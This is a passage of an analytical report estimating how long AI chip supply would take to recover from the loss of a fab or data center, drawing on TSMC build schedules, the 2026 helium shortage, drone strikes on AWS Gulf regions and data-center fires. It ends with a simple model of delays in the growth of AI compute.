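Most of the outages described so far hit fabs that make memory chips or older kinds of processor. The virus and earthquakes at TSMC also affected its newest fabs, but nearly every machine survived. No company has yet had to replace a destroyed fab for AI processors, so any estimate of how long that would take has to start from who else could make the chips and how long a new fab takes to build.

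### Who makes AI chips

An AI chip needs a leading-edge processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. A fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to make the processor. TSMC dominates both processors and packaging, three companies make nearly all the HBM, and ASML is the only company that builds EUV machines.

| Product | Main producers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% |
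| High-bandwidth memory, second quarter of 2026 | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 50%, 33% and 18% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Nearly every major AI chip |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |

The 90 percent figure for logic chips that CNAS repeated in May 2026 comes from a 2024 article in Wired, and the Stimson Center's *Semiconductor Nationalism and the Global Chip Supply Chain* gave 92 percent in 2023. Both estimates predate the 2-nanometer chips that Intel and Samsung began selling in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*.

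More recent figures cover all contract chipmaking, including older processes. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives TSMC 75 percent of that market by revenue, Samsung 6 percent and the Chinese company SMIC 5 percent. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC for their current AI chips, according to Domino Theory, a publication focused on Taiwan.

The main exception is China, where SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips. Domino Theory estimates that in 2025 China produced the equivalent of about 160,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors, compared with about 4 million for American companies. China's share of the two countries' total was therefore about 4 percent. SMIC has trouble making more advanced chips because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has largely blocked ASML from selling EUV machines to China. According to the OECD, fabs need these machines for processes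 of 5 nanometers and below.

The memory market is more flexible. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) shows Samsung's share of HBM rising from 21 to 33 percent in one quarter. The investment bank Bernstein estimates from South Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the following quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue to SK Hynix's $7.6 billion (Kwon, 2026, in the Korean outlet iNews24).

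HBM is a stack of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, and manufacturers can switch some capacity between HBM and ordinary DRAM. When SK Hynix had trouble getting customers to approve its newest HBM in 2026, it switched some production to ordinary DRAM. After an outage at one HBM plant, another company could switch some production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. But HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte, so each gigabyte gained would mean losing three to four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, which AI data centers also need.

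### Why there is so little slack

CNAS concluded in May 2026 that chip production was becoming the main limit on how fast companies could add AI computing power. In 2024 and 2025, the usual limit had been electricity for data centers. Much of CNAS's evidence comes from executives' statements. Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, said TSMC was reaching the limits of its capacity, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the same.

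Prices are better evidence of demand than statements from executives who sell chips, since they have an interest in making demand sound strong. CNAS found that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier. Old chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive. The shortage continued after CNAS published its findings. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines were still full in the third quarter, and Counterpoint Research expected contract chipmakers to stay busy into 2027.

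Manufacturers could have had more capacity by now, but overbuilding had hurt them before. During the pandemic, customers ordered more chips than they needed to be sure of getting enough, and chipmakers expanded to meet demand that later disappeared. TSMC and the big memory makers then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as AI was starting to grow rapidly. Memory makers had even more reason for caution, because repeated gluts had reduced the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. Chipmakers lose a lot of money on an empty fab, whereas their customers bear most of the cost of a shortage.

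By November 2025, Wei said demand for TSMC's advanced processes was about three times its capacity. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Customers have booked its 2-nanometer capacity through 2028, and they reserved all the output of a planned fourth fab in Arizona before TSMC broke ground on it.

An outage on a full line would therefore be much harder to make up than the ones at TSMC in 2018 or Renesas in 2021. A fab that was already running at 100 percent has no spare capacity to replace the lost wafers, so customers must wait until someone opens new capacity or another customer gives up its place in the queue.

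AI companies have some protection against the loss of a fab because phones and laptops use the same advanced processes. For years, AI companies got more chips by outbidding the makers of those products. TSMC can also move capacity between AI chips. In March 2026, when sales of the older H200 to China stalled, Nvidia shifted its TSMC capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin. After the loss of a fab, AI customers could probably take over capacity now used for phones. But TSMC reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, and AI already uses so much of certain lines that less is left to take.

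### What other fabs could make today

TSMC's first Arizona fab is the most obvious alternative to its fabs in Taiwan. It has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. Nvidia's H200 and its successor, Blackwell, both use a 4-nanometer process. The fab can't make Vera Rubin or Google's latest AI chips, which need a 3-nanometer process. TSMC plans to start making 3-nanometer chips in volume at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

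Much of the first fab's capacity also has other uses. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from it in 2026. TSMC says the whole Arizona campus will produce tens of thousands of wafers a month, while a single "Gigafab" in Taiwan can produce about 100,000.

Most AI processors made in Arizona go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, and Domino Theory expects this to continue for several years. TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reported in January that two such plants would open by 2028. If Taiwan became unable to package chips before then, Arizona could still make processors, but few other plants would be ready to finish them. Intel and some specialist companies have their own packaging methods, but chip designers would have to adapt their products to use them.

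Samsung and Intel can make leading-edge processors too. Their first 2-nanometer products were a phone processor and a laptop processor, which are much smaller than AI processors. Size matters because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. A common approximation is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter, and A is the chip's area in square centimeters. If D is 0.2 for a new process, a phone chip of 1 square centimeter would have a yield of 82 percent, but an AI processor of 8 square centimeters would have a yield of only 20 percent. Halving the defects would raise the yields to 90 percent and 45 percent. The real gap is smaller because designers can rescue some flawed AI processors by switching off the faulty parts. Still, a company can be ready to sell phone chips well before it can make AI processors at a reasonable cost. Counterpoint Research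 says Samsung still needs better 2-nanometer yields to win more orders.

Samsung's advanced lines also make the logic chip at the bottom of each stack of its newest HBM, so using them to make replacements for TSMC's processors could reduce the supply of memory those processors need.

A designer also can't have Samsung or Intel make a chip from the design files it prepared for TSMC. Each manufacturer has its own rules for how small and how close together the parts of a chip can be, so moving a large processor from one to another often takes a year or more of redesign and testing. Moving it between two TSMC fabs that use the same process is much easier, although the designer still has to qualify the chip on the new line.

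### How long a new fab takes

TSMC's recent fabs are the best evidence of how long a fab takes to build. The company announced its move to Arizona in 2020 and had been building there for five years by July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). It started building its third Arizona fab around the end of April 2025 (Evertiq, 2025, *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab*). In Taiwan, it planned to start building a 1.4nm fab on November 5, 2025 (AnySilicon, 2025, *TSMC to Break Ground on 1.4nm “A14” Fab on November 5*).

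| TSMC fab | Construction began | Volume production | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first (4 nm) | 2021 | Late 2024 | About 3.5 years |
| Arizona, second (3 nm) | December 2022 | Second half of 2027 (target) | 4.5 to 5 years |
| Arizona, third (2 nm and newer) | April 2025 | By the end of the decade (target) | Up to about 5 years |
| Taiwan (1.4 nm) | November 2025 | 2028 (target) | 2 to 3 years |

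Only the first of these fabs has reached volume production. TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab* gives the end of 2027 as TSMC's target for finishing trial production at the Taiwanese fab. If TSMC meets that target, it will have built the Taiwanese fab in less time than any of the three American fabs takes. It has more experienced builders there, and suppliers close by.

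Constructing the building takes only part of the time needed to open a new fab. TSMC finished the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025, but the production machines don't start arriving until the last quarter of 2026. In between, workers have to turn the structure into a cleanroom and connect the power, gas, water and exhaust. Volume production should follow 7 to 14 months after the first machines arrive. Moving the first wafers through every step takes several of those months, and engineers then need to raise the yield.

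TSMC plans to move machines into its third fab in September 2027. If the remaining steps take as long as at the second fab, volume production could begin between April and November 2028, three to three and a half years after groundbreaking. Production may therefore start earlier than the official target of the end of the decade.

### Machines and people

If a company had to replace a single fab, construction would probably take longer than getting the machines. The company could order most of them while builders worked on the cleanroom. An EUV machine usually takes more than a year to arrive after it is ordered, which is still less time than construction takes. ASML could also give the order priority, as equipment makers did for Renesas after the Naka fire.

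Replacing all of Taiwan's leading-edge capacity could take several years. ASML sold roughly 40 to 55 EUV machines a year in the first half of the 2020s, or about 230 in five years. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports an older TrendForce estimate that Taiwan had 80 percent of the world's capacity for EUV-based processes. If Taiwan had the same share of those 230 machines, replacing them would take all of ASML's output for nearly four years, at 50 machines a year. The wait might be shorter because newer machines process more wafers an hour and ASML could expand production. But some of Taiwan's machines are more than five years old and so are not counted here, which would make the wait longer.

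Skilled staff are harder to count. Domino Theory describes how TSMC relied on engineers flown in from Taiwan to start its Arizona fab, and says American workers' unfamiliarity with its demanding management culture contributed to delays. The good yields in Arizona show that TSMC can teach a process to a new workforce, but the teachers came from Taiwanese fabs that were running the same process every day, and the Arizona team could ask engineers there for help. TSMC could move staff who survived a disaster to a replacement fab, but if it lost contact with most of its engineers in Taiwan, it would have to rediscover some of what they knew.

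Intel and Samsung wouldn't have that problem because they developed their own processes. But they would need more fabs, and they would buy their EUV machines from the same company.

### Older estimates for Taiwan

In 2021, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmakers would take at least three years and cost at least $350 billion. This is the best-known estimate, but it included older chips and came before the AI boom.

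The $350 billion cost is now badly out of date. TSMC's new 1.4-nanometer fab in Taiwan will reportedly cost $48.5 billion, so $350 billion would pay for about seven such projects. TSMC's Arizona plan alone will cost $265 billion, which pays for 12 plants, some of them for packaging, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

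The minimum of three years has held up better, since TSMC took slightly longer than that to get a single American fab into production. But the estimate depends on builders being able to put up many fabs at once, which no country has tried on anything near the necessary scale.

Forecasts of how much production would move abroad also need updating. TrendForce once expected America's share of advanced capacity (16 nanometers and below) to rise from 12 to 17 percent by 2027. TweakTown's *Taiwan is king* quoted an estimate that all of TSMC's foreign fabs would make less than 10 percent of its output. TSMC then planned to spend about $65 billion in Arizona, a quarter of its current plan. It also plans 11 new fabs in Taiwan, so its foreign share will grow more slowly than the Arizona spending suggests. In 2026, the Stimson Center still expected Taiwan to make most advanced chips for the foreseeable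 future.

### The helium shortage of 2026

New fabs would take years to build, but the loss of a supplier doesn't always reduce chip output. On 2 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones stopped helium production in Qatar, which had supplied about a third of the world's helium. Fabs use the gas for cooling wafers, finding leaks and plasma etching. *America's AI Advantage Runs Into Trouble in the Strait of Hormuz* (RealClearWire, April 2026) cited South Korean researchers who said nothing could replace helium for cooling wafers.

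Helium spot prices rose by 40 to 100 percent, and the war stranded about 200 special helium containers near the Strait of Hormuz. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, expected production to stop for at least two to three months and supply to take four to six months to return to normal, even if the war ended at once. A sales executive at VAT, a Swiss company that makes parts for chipmaking equipment, said in late March that the shortage was "already affecting production" there and elsewhere. But TSMC and the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries said they did not expect a significant effect.

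The available figures support the chipmakers. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reported that revenue at the ten largest contract chipmakers rose 11.5 percent in the second quarter, to a record. Su (2026), in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, reported TrendForce's findings that TSMC shipped more wafers than in the previous quarter and that its lines for 3- to 5-nanometer chips stayed full, so higher prices were not hiding a fall in TSMC's output.

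Many of the wafers TSMC shipped that spring had started production before the war. If the helium shortage had forced it to start fewer wafers in March or April, shipments would have suffered mostly in the third quarter. But TSMC's revenue rose another 16 percent in that quarter, and its 3-nanometer lines were still full. Price rises and the new 2-nanometer process account for some of the increase. TSMC may have lost a few wafers to the shortage, but too few to show up in quarterly figures.

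The evidence for memory is weaker. DRAM revenue rose 24.5 percent in the third quarter, mainly because prices went up, according to Park (2026) in iNews24. Samsung did ship more of its newest HBM that quarter. Manara Magazine's *Silicon Casualties* says the war disrupted chip supply but gives no figure for lost output.

Stocks probably covered much of the gap at first. Chipmakers can store only about six weeks' worth of helium because the liquid slowly warms up, but two thirds of the world's supply was still available. If a fab lost a third of its deliveries, it would draw only a third of a week's supply from its stock each week, so a six-week stock would last 18 weeks, enough to outlast a stoppage of two to three months. A fab that had bought all its helium from Qatar would have run out after six weeks unless it found another source.

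After the first 18 weeks, helium stocks alone couldn't have covered a continuing shortage. Fabs can capture and reuse some of their helium, and chipmakers can outbid most other users because the gas is a small part of a wafer's cost. It's unclear how much of the gap reuse and outbidding each covered. The industry had used recycling and stockpiles in 2022, when the war in Ukraine disrupted supplies of neon, a gas that older lithography machines need for their lasers.

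RealClearWire also expected chipmakers to use scarce helium for AI products first, because those products earn the most. Carmakers and buyers of consumer electronics would have felt a shortage first. So AI chip production could have stayed steady even if there were some losses in other chips, although TrendForce's figures for the whole contract chipmaking industry don't show any.

### The fire at ASML

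In January 2022, a fire at ASML's Berlin plant, which makes parts for the company's lithography machines, burned about 200 of the site's 32,000 square meters. The burned area included part of the space where ASML made wafer clamps, which hold a wafer in place inside an EUV machine. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so a long stoppage at the plant could have delayed every new leading-edge fab.

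About two weeks after the fire, ASML said it expected no significant effect on EUV production that year. It shipped more than 50 EUV machines in 2022, close to the roughly 55 it had planned and well above the 42 it sold in 2021. An EUV machine takes many months to build, so ASML had time to make up a delay in one part before final assembly. Machines already in fabs kept running, though ASML had to consider how the fire would affect the supply of spare clamps.

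ASML's recovery from the fire shows that the world's only supplier of a product can recover from an accident before its customers lose much. But the fire was small, and it doesn't show what would happen if ASML lost a whole assembly plant.

The helium shortage was a much larger loss, but it was easier to spread across fabs because each could use a little less, draw on its stock or pay more. Lost fab capacity is harder to replace because no one keeps spare 3-nanometer production lines idle.

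### How firm is "years"?

A damaged leading-edge fab would probably take months to recover, as Naka did, if the building was sound and most of the machines survived. Recovery would take longer than Naka's if the accident destroyed several EUV machines, and the fab's chips would take longer to reach customers than Naka's did because they go through more steps. But a dozen or so recoveries support an estimate in months.

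The estimate for replacing a destroyed fab is based on how long companies take to build new ones, not on past cases of replacement. CNAS gives two to four years, sometimes longer, and TSMC's schedules range from just over two years to about five. These timelines are for ordinary investments, which have to stay within budget and wait for permits. In an emergency, a government could speed up construction by waiving rules and paying for crews to work around the clock. Renesas restarted its Naka fab in 2011 in less than half the time it had first forecast, largely because of outside help.

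An emergency program would still have to build a cleanroom, install and adjust hundreds of machines, and run wafers through a process that takes about four months. Finishing in under 18 months seems unlikely, even with unlimited money.

Fabs already under construction would shorten the wait. If TSMC lost a 3-nanometer fab in Taiwan today, the second Arizona fab could begin to replace it within about a year. But TSMC planned the Arizona fab as additional capacity, so using it as a replacement would remove some of the supply growth customers expected, and AI computing would grow more slowly for a while.

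If the world lost all of Taiwan's leading-edge capacity, the fabs under construction elsewhere would be far too few to replace it, and most of the people best qualified to build more might be out of reach. Four years or more seems a reasonable guess for a full replacement, mainly because it would need so many EUV machines, but that guess could easily be wrong by several years. TSMC's Arizona project is the closest precedent, but TSMC carried it out while its Taiwanese fabs, engineers and packaging plants were all still working.

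## How fast do data centers recover from damage?

A data center is a building full of servers, the computers that run websites, banking apps and AI models. After serious damage, customers can often move their work to other sites within hours to weeks, so they may be back to normal before the building is repaired. Repairing power and cooling takes weeks to months, and replacing destroyed chips and buildings usually takes longer. Fab customers, by contrast, often wait months for chips after the machines restart.

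There is no public record of anyone losing a large AI training site, so the best evidence comes from ordinary cloud computing, where companies rent servers instead of owning them.

### Drone strikes in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had one group of data centers, or "region," in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain. Each region had three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power supply, so the other zones can keep working if one fails.

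On 1 March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit AWS facilities in the UAE. Reuters called the strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data center, according to The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

One UAE zone lost power at about 4 p.m. local time. AWS had designed its main storage service to survive the loss of a zone, and it kept working normally. Less than 19 hours later, AWS confirmed that a second zone had lost power. Customers could no longer start new servers anywhere in the region, and many attempts to store or retrieve data failed, according to the AWS updates reproduced in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026). *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that standard backup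 arrangements failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once.

AWS at first described a "localized power issue." By 3 March it had confirmed that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that another drone had landed near a facility in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. AWS's public updates don't include the number of servers destroyed, so it's hard to tell how much of the later delay came from lost hardware and how much from electrical repairs.

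AWS's estimates for the UAE grew steadily longer.

| Date of update (UTC) | Expected recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 March, 06:46 | "Multiple hours away" |
| 2 March, 14:22 | At least a day |
| 3 March, 00:19 | "Prolonged" |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | One zone's data and resources lost for good; no date for the region |

The early estimates came before anyone had fully assessed the buildings. After the 2011 earthquake, Renesas overestimated the stoppage at Naka instead, and its first forecast was twice the actual length.

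The Bahrain outage looked less serious at first. Only one of the region's three zones had lost power, and AWS advised customers to use the other two, according to updates in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Then drone activity disrupted the region again in late March. MongoDB, a database company that runs its service on AWS, listed its Bahrain systems as not operational on 1 April in its log, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that a second zone was disrupted in April, which took the whole region offline.

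On 15 September, AWS gave up on recovering anything that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that AWS had "exhausted every option" in Bahrain. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones. One of them had been operating normally in early March, so the region's condition seems to have worsened after the first strikes.

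According to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and would report on progress "in the coming months." For Bahrain, it promised only a further update in early 2027. More than six months after the strikes, AWS had given no date for full service in either region.

Status trackers can make recovery look much faster than it is. Pingoru marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days, although the region was still offline. MongoDB marked its report as resolved in September to tidy up its status page, but said in the same entry that the problem was continuing.

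The war probably caused part of the delay. AWS had to put its workers' safety first, and further attacks could have damaged new equipment. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in early April that Amazon had told employees to give both regions lower priority. Another company, Pure Data Centre Group, paused its planned investments in the Middle East, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. The Gulf recovery times therefore reflect business decisions as well as repair speed. An owner with one vital site might have tried much harder to restore it.

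### How customers moved their work

Some AWS customers recovered within two days. Careem, a ride-hailing company in Dubai, moved its services to other AWS regions overnight and was fully operational by Tuesday, 3 March, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. The delivery company Talabat and several financial firms also recovered quickly. EnterpriseAM, a business news site, moved its website and restored missing data by hand from its office systems. The same morning, the app and contact center of the bank ADCB were still down.

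A restored service could still be limited. Kong, whose software manages the connections between other programs, had part of its system running in another region on 2 March. Customers' programs could connect to it, but customers couldn't change settings, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).

AWS changed its storage software so that the UAE region could work with fewer zones, and by 3 March customers could save and read new files there. Old data was the main obstacle, because many files saved before the strikes remained inaccessible until AWS repaired the hardware. Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* reproduces a 4 March update in which AWS said it had suspended the automatic deletion of old backups to preserve what was left.

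Customers with copies of their data in another region didn't have to wait for the repairs. In Bahrain, customers without copies had about four weeks between the first strike and the loss of the region, and AWS urged them from the first day to copy their data elsewhere. After the Bahrain region went offline, MongoDB could offer no way to recover data that existed only there. Most customers in both regions had moved by September.

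Finding room for the displaced work was fairly easy because the two regions were a small part of AWS. Amazon waived all usage charges there for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*. Amazon reported AWS sales of $42.2 billion for the second quarter, or about $14 billion a month, so the Gulf regions accounted for roughly 1 percent. A company that lost its main AI training site would have to move a far larger share of its work.

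### Fires in Daejeon and Strasbourg

Two fires show how recovery goes in peacetime, when repair crews can work safely and suppliers can deliver.

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were moving backup batteries. Firefighters took about 22 hours to put out the fire, which destroyed 96 government computer systems. Shutting down the site took more than 500 others offline. Some important services, including postal banking, returned within days. Nearly all the systems were running again by mid-November, and the last ones came back around the end of December, three months after the fire.

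Most of these systems hadn't burned, but staff still had to restore power and cooling and clean soot off the surviving equipment before switching it on. Many systems also relied on others that were still down. The Naka fab had similar trouble with soot in 2021, but a server can return to service as soon as staff have cleaned and tested it.

The fire also destroyed an online drive where civil servants kept 858 terabytes of files. Officials said the drive was too large to back up elsewhere. In principle, a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could have copied all of it in about 19 hours.

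On 10 March 2021, a fire at the French cloud company OVHcloud's Strasbourg site destroyed one of its four data centers and damaged another, and the company had to switch off all four. OVHcloud started bringing back servers in the undamaged buildings within about two weeks. It never reopened the damaged building as before, and moved the usable servers to other sites. OVHcloud builds its own servers, which helped it replace thousands of them within weeks. Some customers lost data permanently because their backups were at the same site.

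### Repairing and rebuilding

A data center can reopen in stages more easily than a fab because its servers mostly run independently, whereas a fab without one essential machine may finish no chips. If power and cooling return to a fifth of the building, the owner can usually restore about a fifth of the computing.

But some equipment serves the whole site. The largest transformers, which reduce the voltage of electricity from the grid, are among the hardest parts to replace. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in the United States at 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid. Switchgear, which routes and cuts off current, and large backup generators can also take a year or more to arrive.

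These are waiting times for ordinary orders. After an accident, an owner could take a transformer meant for another project, buy a used one or run the site on its own generators for a while. Several smaller transformers can sometimes replace a large one. A company with many data centers under construction would have plenty of equipment to redirect, though each diverted part would delay another site.

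Companies have recently built whole AI clusters in less time than the average wait for a transformer.

| Cluster | What the company built | Time |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus, Memphis, 2024 | 100,000 AI processors in an existing factory | 122 days |
| Expansion of Colossus, 2024–2025 | Another 100,000 processors | 92 days |
| OpenAI and Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, 2024–2025 | The first two buildings on an empty site | About 15 months |

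xAI saved time by using an existing building, and it brought in mobile gas turbines because the grid couldn't yet supply enough power. In Abilene, the builders had to start from the ground. Both projects depended on chips and electrical equipment that the companies had largely arranged in advance. After a sudden loss, nobody would have placed those orders, so construction times alone give too hopeful an estimate.

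A damaged data center may still have its grid connection, foundations and permits. Getting a new connection is often the slowest part of building one. If only the servers were lost, the owner might need just a few months to recover once new chips arrived. According to Nvidia, which supplies xAI, training on xAI's Colossus began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. A new fab, by comparison, needs many months after its first machines arrive.

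Rebuilding a large AI data center probably takes between several months and two years, if the owner can get the chips. That is faster than building a fab, but this estimate is based on new construction, not on any case where a company replaced a destroyed AI cluster.

### Why a training run is harder to move

A website can run on a few servers almost anywhere, and its owner can move it piece by piece. Answering users' questions with a finished AI model is similar, because each copy of the model works separately on a fairly small group of chips. But training a large model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. These chips all work on the same model and have to exchange results every few seconds, so they need very fast connections between them.

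To move a training run, a company therefore has to find a large block of suitable chips that are already connected to each other. If the new chips are of a different type, engineers may have to rewrite and test parts of the software. Google has trained models across several data centers at once, but this requires specially designed software and fast links between the sites. Few companies have a large idle cluster. Justin Copie, who runs a company that sells AWS services, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. He has an interest in saying so, but rising rents for old AI chips also suggest that capacity is scarce.

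Completed training work is much easier to save. Software regularly stores a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which training can resume. Companies need checkpoints anyway because parts of large clusters often fail. While training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 processors, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too seldom means repeating more work after a failure. A common approximation for the best interval, published by the computer scientist John Young in 1974, is:

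best interval = √(2 × time to save a checkpoint × average time between failures)

If saving takes one minute and a failure occurs every three hours, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes. On average, each failure then sets the run back about 10 minutes, plus the time it takes to restart.

A checkpoint stored only at the training site would be lost if the site burned down. Sending a copy elsewhere is fairly quick. If a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and its checkpoint uses 14 bytes for each, the file is 14 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits a second can send that in about 20 minutes. The company also needs copies of its software and training data at the other site, but it can send most of those in advance.

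Little of the delay would come from lost work. Suppose a training run needs 90 days on 100,000 chips, and the company loses the site on day 60, six hours after the last checkpoint stored off-site. The company takes two weeks to find 50,000 similar chips elsewhere and restart the run. At half the earlier speed, the last 30 days of training take 60, and repeating the lost six hours takes 12. The run finishes about 44 days late. Finding chips and restarting account for 14 days of the delay, the slower speed for 30, and the lost work for half a day.

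The company might do better if it owned other large clusters. It could pause experiments or serve fewer users and give the training run a full set of 100,000 chips. If the switch took three days, the run would finish only about three days late. But the paused work would be late too. The company would also have less computing in total until it got replacement chips, and it would have to compete with other buyers for them.

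## How much would a gap in chip supply slow the growth of AI computing?

When chip production stops, the chips already in data centers keep running, so the world's computing power stops growing but doesn't fall. Destroying a data center, by contrast, reduces it at once. A simple model can convert both kinds of loss into a delay in reaching a given amount of computing power. If all deliveries of AI chips stopped for three months, the world would at first be three months behind. A year later it would be about one month behind, provided production had returned to its old trend. A two-week outage at one fab would usually cause a delay of a day or two.

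### How fast AI computing grows

The model's two main quantities are installed compute, which is the total computing power of AI chips already running in data centers, and chip flow, which is the computing power of new AI chips delivered in a given period.

Chip flow has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). In January 2026, Epoch AI had estimated that it doubled every seven months, but that estimate went back to 2022 and so included the surge after ChatGPT's release. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's newest chips began to sell.

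Installed compute is harder to measure. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total had tripled in a year, faster than the flow of new chips is growing now.

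The growth rates of chip sales and installed compute should converge, because chips from earlier years soon become a small part of the total. The two rates were already close at the end of 2025. Cumulative sales rose 25% in the last quarter of that year, from about 16 million to 20 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, the total doubles in a little over nine months, so nine months is a reasonable doubling time for installed compute too.

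### Losing chips that are already running

Suppose installed compute doubles every *d* months, and the world suddenly loses a fraction *f* of it. Then:

delay at first = d × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

The logarithm gives the number of doublings lost. Losing half of all installed compute undoes one doubling, which sets the world back 8 months if *d* is 8 months.

The delay then shrinks as new chips arrive. If chip flow stays on its old trend, the missing amount stays the same while the total keeps doubling. After *t* months:

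delay after t months = d × log₂(1 / (1 − f × 2^(−t/d)))

In the example, the lost chips would have made up 18 percent of the total a year later, and the delay shrinks to about 2.2 months. With Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time, the delay is 9 months at first and 2.9 months a year later. The effect lasts longer when growth is slower because the lost chips' share of the total falls more slowly.

Losing half the world's AI computing is an extreme case. The largest known AI data center has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If installed compute has grown 2.5-fold since the end of 2025, the world now has 30 to 40 million, so this site holds 4 or 5 percent of the total. Losing it would set back the growth of the world's AI computing by 15 to 20 days, though the company using the site could lose far more time.

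### Losing new chips

Now suppose the data centers are unharmed but no AI chips arrive for three months. Installed compute stays flat, so it is exactly three months behind schedule when deliveries resume, whatever the doubling time. The delay after that depends on how much the factories can make.

If production returns to its old trend, factories make as many chips each month as they would have made without the stop, and the world is missing only three months' worth of chips. With an eight-month doubling time, those chips would have been 23 percent of the total when deliveries resumed but only 8 percent a year later, leaving a delay of about one month. If production instead remains three months behind its old trend, the delay stays at three months.

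| Delay in months, by doubling time | 7 months | 8 months | 9 months (latest estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of installed compute lost: at first | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Half of installed compute lost: a year later | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| No new chips for three months: when deliveries resume | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A year after that, production back on its old trend | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| A year after that, growth path shifted | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

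A return to the old trend is a reasonable assumption if the damaged fab can be repaired by its owner. Other companies keep building and equipping fabs in the meantime, so total capacity is back on schedule once the damaged fab recovers. The delay shrinks faster if that fab has spare capacity to replace some of the lost chips.

The shifted path is closer to what happens after a fab is destroyed, because replacing it takes builders and lithography machines meant for expansion. But it probably overstates the delay, because some of the growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Spending growth of about 70 percent a year would account for the rest of the 2.5-fold annual increase. If the loss delayed expansion by three months but didn't slow the improvement in chips, the lasting delay would be about 1.7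 months. It would be longer if the lost fab had been due to introduce the process that the next chips needed.

Most outages affect only part of the supply. If a plant that makes a tenth of the world's AI chips stops for two weeks, growth in AI computing is delayed by a tenth of that time, or about 1.4 days. A year later, the delay has shrunk to about half a day. If the outage also ruins a fifth of the plant's unfinished wafers, and each wafer takes four months to make, the plant loses another 24 days of output, which brings the initial delay to just under four days. An outage at this plant like the 2021 fire at Naka, which lost about two months of output including scrap, would cause a delay of about six days. A company that got all its chips from the damaged plant would be much worse off.

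Permanently losing the same plant would cause a much longer delay. If chip supply stayed 10% below its old trend, the delay would reach 0.8 months after a year and eventually about 1.4 months.

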